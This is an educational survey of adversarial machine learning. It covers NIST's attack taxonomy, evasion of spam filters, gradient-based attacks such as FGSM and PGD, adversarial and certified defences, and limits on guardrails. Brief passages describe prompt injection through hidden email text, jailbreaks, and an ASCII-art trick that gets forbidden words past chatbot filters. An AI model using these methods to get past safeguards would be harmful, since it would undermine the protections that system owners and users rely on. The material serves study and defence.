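# Adversarial machine learning: attacks on deployed AI systems and the ethical case for safeguards

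## What is adversarial machine learning?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, face recognition, malware detectors and chatbots, learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Attackers can make these systems fail by feeding them misleading inputs, tampering with the data they learn from, or querying them until they output private information. The field's first examples came from spam filters.

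### Models, training and gradients

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a common kind of spam filter, the linear classifier, which has a threshold and one number (a weight) for each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above the threshold. In a filter with a threshold of 4, "prize" might have weight 3, "free" 2, and "meeting" −2. A message with "free" and "prize" scores 5 and goes to the junk folder. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3, so the message reaches the inbox. A large neural network is also a function with parameters, but it has billions of them, arranged in layers.

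To train the model, the developer collects examples with known answers, here messages that people have marked as spam or not, and chooses a loss, a formula whose value is large when the model's answers are wrong and small when they are right. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. Most modern systems do this with a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this many times. For example, if the model has failed to flag a spam message containing "free", the step raises the weight of "free".

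Developers train language models the same way but with a different loss, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the next word in a text. They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of good answers and on people's ratings, partly to curb harmful outputs.

After training, the model is deployed on new inputs, and its parameters normally stay fixed. An attacker can still use the same calculus as the people who trained the model, but to calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the *input*. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that this gradient gives exactly the direction in which the output changes fastest. For the linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, so a spammer can use it to see which words to drop and which to add.

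### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by what the attacks exploit, the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems. The US standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the report in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025, and it provides the field's reference vocabulary. Its guidance is voluntary. NIST planned to update the report every year, but in November 2026 its catalogue still listed the 2025 edition as the final one.

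In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive ones, which choose a label or a number, as a spam filter does, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Within each kind, they sort attacks by when they happen (during training or after deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Security engineers call a statement of those last three a threat model. Biggio and Roli show that a threat model is useful because it turns finding the best attack into an optimisation problem, which a defender can solve before an attacker does.

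The categories of attackers' goals for predictive systems come from ordinary computer security. An attacker may target availability, so that other people cannot use the system; integrity, so that it gives the answers the attacker wants; or privacy, so that it leaks information about its training data or its own workings. Generative systems have a further category, misuse enablement, which means bypassing the restrictions the owner has put on the system's outputs. This category fits slightly awkwardly with the others because the victim of misuse may be someone who has never used the system, whereas an attack on availability harms the system's owner or users.

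Attackers vary in their capabilities. Some can insert or alter training examples, sometimes without being able to choose the labels. Others can change the model's parameters or source code, or alter the inputs it receives in use. Many can only send queries and read the answers. Attackers of generative systems may also control resources, meaning the web pages and documents a model reads while it works.

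The table shows the main classes of attack on one company's spam filter. In the last two rows, the company has added a language model behind the filter to read and draft mail for the staff.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | At the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | A spammer adds everyday office words to an advert until it gets through. |
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | A spammer stuffs junk mail with ordinary business words, so that the retrained filter starts to block real invoices. |
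| Model poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Someone at the supplier alters the filter's weights before delivery. |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Integrity | An insider plants training messages so that any mail with a certain rare phrase passes. |
| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Availability | A rival sends messages that take so much computing to process that the mail queue stalls. |
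| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Someone works out from the filter's scores whether a particular letter was in the training data. |
| Data reconstruction | Deployment | Privacy | Someone recovers the contents of private letters in the training data. |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | A competitor sends thousands of test messages and trains a copy on the verdicts. |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Text hidden in an email makes the language model forward the reader's mail to a stranger. |
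| Jailbreak | Deployment | Misuse | An employee talks the language model into writing a scam letter that its developer trained it to refuse. |

Model extraction counts as a privacy attack even when it involves no personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this field also uses "privacy" for secrets about the model, where other security specialists would say "confidentiality".

NIST also changed one of its labels. In January 2024 it listed "abuse" attacks, meaning the planting of false information in a web page or document that an AI system would later absorb. The 2025 edition replaced "abuse" with "misuse". In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, lead author Apostol Vassilev described this as a renaming to cover a wider range of exploits. In practice the meaning also changed, since planting text in a source now belongs mainly under indirect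 prompt injection, while misuse covers jailbreaks and other ways around a model's restrictions.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it tests a system against the worst that could happen. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between, and might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli think that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animals knows that its training pictures showed animals. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has to know, or find out, what kind of features it uses, because padding the malware with code that never runs won't work if the detector monitors what programs do when they run.

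### What the subject leaves out

Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental errors, such as a filter throwing away a wedding invitation, out of the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, however much damage they do. There is also a technical reason to separate accidents from attacks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) note that learning methods already existed for data that drift over time, as the wording of ordinary mail does. Those methods do not allow for data that change because of the filter, as happens when somebody is trying to beat it.

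NIST makes a similar distinction in its plans for handling AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This would group misuse with malfunction, whereas the 2025 taxonomy treats attempts to enable misuse as attacks.

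Adversarial machine learning also excludes ordinary software flaws. A thief with the mail administrator's password can switch off the spam filter, but the same theft would work against any program, and Vassilev and colleagues leave it to traditional cybersecurity. Intruders can use either kind of attack, so defenders need to know about both.

Criminals also use AI to write phishing mail or to attack other people's computers, but that is a different subject because the AI system is not the target. NIST's preliminary draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, as summarised in Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Adversarial machine learning belongs under the first.

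Generative adversarial networks share only the word "adversarial" with adversarial machine learning. They are a method for training a generative model in which a developer makes two neural networks compete. One produces artificial data, such as photographs, and the other tries to tell it from real data. The game is zero-sum, so one network's gain is the other's loss, and the aim is output with the same statistics as the real data. Both networks belong to the same developer, and nobody is under attack. The shared word causes confusion when people map research fields by keyword.

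### From spam filters to language models

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, with work on spam, and call the 2014 date given in many papers a misconception. Research on tampering with training data may be older, since *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li among the earliest work on learning from data that an adversary has modified.

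In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues noticed that standard spam filters did well at first and then got worse. Spammers had learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when filter makers caught up, the spammers found new tricks. Dalvi's team modelled this as a game in which the filter's owner is harmed by its mistakes and the spammer loses something with every change to a message, because an advert that has changed too much no longer sells anything. They worked out the least damaging set of changes that would get a given message past the filter, then built a filter that accounted for those changes. In their spam experiments, it could greatly outperform standard filters, though they had to assume that the spammer knew the original filter completely.

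A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter, which they found unrealistic. Their attacker can only submit messages and see the verdicts, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker turns the blocked message into the other one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight in the filter. For a filter that looks only at whether words are present, they proved that working out even the sign of every weight (whether a word counts for or against a message) is computationally intractable in general. Even without knowing all the signs, the attacker can use a manageable number of queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

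Researchers once hoped that more complicated, nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could devise worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack did poorly because it was suited to linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used the nonlinear model's own gradient and easily evaded PDF malware detectors. The earlier success rate was low because the attack was weak, which is a good reason to state the threat model before reporting such a rate.

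Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep networks, in work that Biggio and Roli date to 2014. They were studying what image-recognition networks had learned, not security, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected visible differences in the objects or the background, but the changes were almost imperceptible. This finding drew large numbers of computer-vision researchers into the field. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on such attacks and their countermeasures in two years. By July 2024, Vassilev and colleagues reported more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning as a whole since 2021. The two counts differ in scope, but the field has clearly grown.

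After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, much of the attention moved to language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a passage that someone only wanted summarised can act as a command, which makes prompt injection possible. NIST's document followed this shift. Its part on generative systems changed most between the 2024 and 2025 editions, SC Media reported, and it gained a section on agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions.

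### Why NIST holds that no defence is foolproof

In January 2024 NIST announced that there was not yet a foolproof way to protect AI from misdirection, and Vassilev added that anyone who says otherwise is "selling snake oil". One reason was that training datasets are too large for people to check and filter.

Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. In the 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and the next attack may defeat them. The report also cites results about the limits of defences. One result is that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.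 Another is that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so putting a detector in front of the model does not make the problem easier.

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents the proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement. According to Vassilev's theorem, for any such checker, there is a true statement that it can never verify.

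The statement has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a very large n. Then someone could write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs, stops at the first pair the checker verifies, and prints the prompt. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so the whole program is much shorter than n bits. Yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

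This is Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's argument, and it concerns how complex a prompt is, not whether it does harm. The prompts in the proof even come from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocked everything would be useless but would let no attack through, and the proof does not use the requirement that acceptable prompts should pass. NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get past the guardrails needs a further step that the proof does not supply.

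The practical case is stronger. Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all. People can also disguise a request in a great many ways. Vassilev and colleagues complain that defences that look powerful when published often fail quickly against attacks their inventors had not foreseen.

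Defence is still worthwhile, because the theorem gives attackers no method for finding successful prompts, and every update to the guardrails can block prompts that used to work. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. The spammer in the 2004 game stops at much the same point, when disguising the message would cost more than getting it through is worth.

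## How can a small change to an input fool a model, and can this be prevented?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in a way people barely notice, to make a trained model give a wrong output. To find one, the attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts a single input until the loss is large, whereas training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small.

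For an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L is the loss, and ε limits the size of the change. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers usually measure size with one of two formulas, called norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. A digital image typically stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss for that label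 instead.

### Many tiny changes add up

The weakness is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear image classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and labels a picture "cat" when the total score is above zero. A certain picture scores +1. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so all 1,000 changes lower it by 2, to −1. The classifier no longer labels the picture "cat", although no input has changed by more than 0.02.

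Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who can change each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. The same attack on ten inputs instead of 1,000 would shift the score by only 0.02. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

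Random noise of the same size does far less harm because most of the changes cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs went up or down by 0.02 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.06. This is why a model can work well on grainy pictures and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors suspected that it is close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

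δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (ink). A type of network that normally misread about 1% of the digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Photographs need a much smaller change. GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, gave a different answer after a change of 0.007 per value, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

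A single step can fail because the gradient changes as the input moves, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The attacker starts from a random change within the limit, calculates the gradient, and moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If any value is now more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". The attacker then repeats the process from the new input. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, taking ten steps per picture to train their models and 40 for most of their tests.

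### Attacks without access to the gradient

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target model's gradients but can often use those of a substitute model instead. The attacker trains the substitute, crafts adversarial examples on it with full knowledge of its parameters, and sends them to the target. This works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model often fools others, even those with different architectures and training data. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "universal" perturbations, single changes that make a model misclassify most of the images they are added to and that carry over to other networks.

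Adversarial examples crafted on one model do not always fool another. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, their success depends on how vulnerable the target model is and how complex the substitute model used to craft them is. In one comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, a hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the examples crafted on an ordinary version of it, while the ordinary version misclassified 40.9% of those crafted on the hardened one.

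The attacker can also query the target model directly. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it in random steps along the boundary between the two labels, keeping only the steps that bring it closer to the original picture and leave the label wrong. Lowd and Meek described a similar idea in 2005, in which a spammer turns a blocked message into one that passes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An operator can make these attacks harder by limiting queries, but that doesn't stop attacks developed on a substitute model that was trained without querying the target.

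### Why models have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly, whereas many researchers had blamed extreme nonlinearity when Szegedy's team found these examples. Designers build networks out of nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but this lets many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their crude one-step attack works and that simple linear models have the same weakness.

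Later measurements count against the linear explanation. If it were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear region, a part of the input space where the network behaves exactly like a linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The one-step attack works despite this, so its success is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it first appeared. The explanation also doesn't show why training would give weight to patterns that people can't see.

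Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns attackers exploit also help the model get the right answer. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature g be any function that turns an input x into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning the mean of y·g(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the mean stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Some useful features are not robust, because they predict the label well on ordinary pictures but an attacker can reverse them with a small change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns both robust and non-robust features.

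The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The researchers gave each training picture a new label, then added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign that label. For example, they might label a picture of a dog "cat" and alter it almost invisibly so that the network classified it as a cat. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Only the adversarial changes linked the label "cat" to real cats in the training set, so they must have contained information about cats.

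Some visible, robust features may have leaked into the altered pictures along with the fragile ones. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues addressed the problem in a second version of the experiment by giving every picture in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. Visible features now pointed to the wrong answer, so any leakage should have lowered the score, but the network still got 43.7% right.

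This explanation also accounts for transfer, since models that learn from similar data tend to find the same fragile features. The team trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

This account has limits, some of which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features, so adversarial examples must have other causes too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in general, because the 2019 experiments extracted them only from networks trained on labelled data. The experiments show only that the features help such networks, which doesn't establish that they are real properties of cats and dogs.

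A more recent explanation is geometric. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real pictures of one class vary substantially in only about ten independent directions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently called "cat" varied in about 3,060. Most of these images look like noise to a person. This set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so any picture of a dog lies close to some image that the network calls a cat.

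If this is right, networks that resist attack better should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks, though even the most robust ones had sets with about 250 directions, far more than real pictures have. This is a correlation, however, and the sampling method may exaggerate the numbers. Each sample starts as random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so the spread of the samples partly reflects where the search began. The 2019 experiments are stronger evidence of a cause because researchers changed the features in the training data and observed the effect. The two accounts are compatible, because a network that labels images "cat" based on fragile patterns alone will also give that label to a vast number of images that don't look like cats.

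### Stickers on road signs

Fooling a model is harder with a physical object, such as a road sign, than with a digital file. Cameras capture the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and any of these variations can disrupt a calculated pattern. Attackers can allow for this with a technique called expectation over transformation. They simulate many views of the altered object, calculate the gradient for each, and use the average to adjust the alteration so that it works across the range of views.

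Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eykholt's team put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a classifier to misidentify the signs. The team designed the stickers to work under varied physical conditions. The stickers are visible, but a driver could take them for graffiti or wear.

The experiment, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a white-box attack, targeted a sign classifier rather than a whole self-driving car. A classifier only has to name a sign, while an object detector must first find it in a larger scene. The detector considers many overlapping boxes of different sizes, so an attacker has to fool it in several of them at once. A later attack called ShapeShifter was designed for this harder problem.

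### Defences that only hid the gradient

A developer can defend against gradient attacks by making the gradient useless, for example by passing every picture through a filter that has no usable derivative or transforming it at random before classifying it. Standard attacks then fail, which can make the defence look stronger than it is, because the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker could find them another way.

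Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were presented, without formal proof, as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on hiding the gradient in some way. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's inventors had set for the attacker. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the six, each tested on its own, to between 0% and 9%, while the seventh kept 55%.

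Each way of hiding the gradient needed its own countermeasure:

- **Filters without a derivative.** A filter that cleans up a picture returns something very close to what went in. The attacker runs the picture through the real filter, but calculates the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, yet over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.
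- **Random transformations.** The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as with the views of a road sign.
- **Long chains of computation.** Some defences process the input in a loop, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradient. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the model's parameters should do better than one who doesn't. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one has probably got stuck. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time, since they can replace the entire picture. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that the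 gradient attack missed, the gradient attack isn't working properly.

These results helped make adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence under test, the standard for judging a new defence. They were still needed after 2018. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later study in which Florian Tramèr's team used adaptive attacks to get around 13 more published defences. Testing a defence only against well-known attacks shows whether it stops those attacks, but a real attacker can invent another. For the same reason, any measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower but never raise.

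Adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled work and no two are alike, so they are hard to use for ranking defences. As a compromise, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, restricts the kinds of model it accepts, and invites people to submit better attacks. On its list from late 2020, an undefended model was 0% accurate under attack, and four of the defences scored less than 2%.

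### Adversarial training

One of the two defences that didn't hide the gradient in the 2018 study was adversarial training, as developed by Aleksander Madry's team. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The method puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker searches for the worst change to each training picture. In the outer part, the developer searches for parameters θ that keep the loss small despite that change. In practice, the training program takes a batch of pictures, attacks each one with a few steps of PGD, and adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the attacked pictures their original, correct labels. It generates new attacks for the next batch because the parameters have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer work.

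In an early version of this defense in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of normal digits and digits altered by their one-step attack. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%. When the hardened network was wrong, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

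Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD usually finds a bad change but not provably the worst one. It also protects best against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection against attacks under a different norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool for testing robust models. It reports tests of ten RobustBench models under several norms and argues that such tests expose worst-case failures that testing under a single norm misses.

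The method also needs far more computation and data than ordinary training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, using ten attack steps per picture multiplies the computation for each round of training by about nine. Their best model trained on 500 million samples, most of them made by image generators, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, three percentage points above the previous record.

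They also estimated how much the method could improve with more computing. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results and extended them. The curves flatten near 90%. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain, and it assumes the training methods of the time, but it suggests that more computing alone is a poor way to reach human performance, even on tiny pictures.

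### Randomised smoothing and certified robustness

Some defences come with a proof. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed and improved, takes any classifier and builds a new one by vote. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise (noise that follows the bell curve) to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. No change to the input with an ℓ2 size below a certain radius R can alter the result:

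R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the original classifier assigns the most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it assigns the second most common label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

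The proof works because a small move shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among classifiers that start with 90% of votes for "cat", the one that loses them fastest as the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the share of "cat" votes after a move of length d is Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority until d reaches 0.64, where its share falls to one half. They also proved that no larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the classifier.

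Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them from samples, which requires running the network many times. The guarantee therefore holds with a very high probability that the user can choose. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, whether or not that answer is correct.

A radius of 0.64 is small. Within it, an attacker can change one colour value by about 163 of its 255 steps, 1,000 values by about 5 steps each, or all 150,528 values of a photograph by less than half a step each. The usual attack limit for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4 steps on every value, which has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Guaranteeing against all changes of that size would need nearly ten times the radius.

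More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with noise of 0.25 got 67% of ordinary photographs right, and 49% of all the photographs had a correct answer guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. With noise of 1.0, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 44%, and only 12% of the photographs had a correct answer guaranteed within a radius of 3.0.

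Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network is robust by analysing its calculations, without adding noise. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising, but note that it scales badly to large networks, takes a lot of computing time and handles only some kinds of arithmetic.

### Current scores and the cost in accuracy

Progress on the standard benchmarks has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was 65.87% in late 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best score of 75.28% in July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The table shows the top model on each of the four lists. The last column shows how much ordinary accuracy all the robust models on each list lose on average, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

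| Pictures | Attack limit | Top model: accuracy under attack | Top model: ordinary accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

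The measured loss of accuracy depends on the comparison. The 186 robust models score between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points lower on average than the best ordinary model on each benchmark. Part of that gap arises because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but about half of Bunzel's matches use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss is between 4 and 14 points. If a system sorts millions of ordinary pictures and is rarely attacked, a loss of that size can mean it makes more mistakes in total with the defence than without it.

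Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent. According to the theory of fragile features, a model that has to ignore patterns that really do predict the label will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. But the trade-off doesn't hold for every problem. In 2014, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on handwritten digits, and Ilyas and colleagues constructed a simple case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training doesn't find it. Nobody has achieved this on photographs. Bunzel's data contains two exceptions to the trade-off, in which a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points or less.

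Newer work involves the same trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training. For a small network on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a group of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

There is less evidence on multimodal models, which handle pictures and text together. Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2025 that some studies found these models more resistant to attack, while in others researchers fooled them by attacking the picture and the text at once. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. The images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. A meaningless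 string of letters gave much the same result. But they counted a score of 0.6 or more as a strong match, and a real photograph with a simple description typically scores about 0.3. The study shows that CLIP gives very high scores to nonsense but doesn't measure how often an attacker could make it misread a real photograph.

### Do small-change limits describe real attackers?

Most of these results assume an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. Critics object that real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. Someone trying to get a fake login page past a detector needs the page to fool its victims, but the change doesn't have to be invisible. Vassilev and colleagues report that when researchers examined pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector, they found attackers had used simple edits such as cropping and blurring. Those edits change many pixels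 by a large amount, as do stickers on a road sign.

The limit makes little sense in other fields. Malware has to keep working after the attacker changes it, and altering each byte slightly would break it. Text has no small steps between one word and the next. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The drawing keeps the word's meaning even though it is a completely different string of characters.

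The limit can also be too generous. It is supposed to ensure that the correct label stays correct, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under attack. They showed these attacked pictures to three people and to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and judged that 727 no longer showed what the label said. In 39% of those 727, most of the human judges saw the same wrong object as the model. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people were members of the research team, so the exact number should be treated with caution, but some of the "errors" on the leaderboard are clearly reasonable answers.

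The objection is therefore valid against anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of security. A model with 75% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks might do much worse against stickers, crops or blurring. The research is still useful, because a precise limit on the attacker's changes lets researchers compare defences fairly, prove guarantees, and catch defences that merely hide their gradients. They could do none of this with a threat defined only as "whatever an attacker might do". A low score is also informative, because if changes that people can't see defeat a model, an attacker with more freedom will have at least as many ways to succeed.

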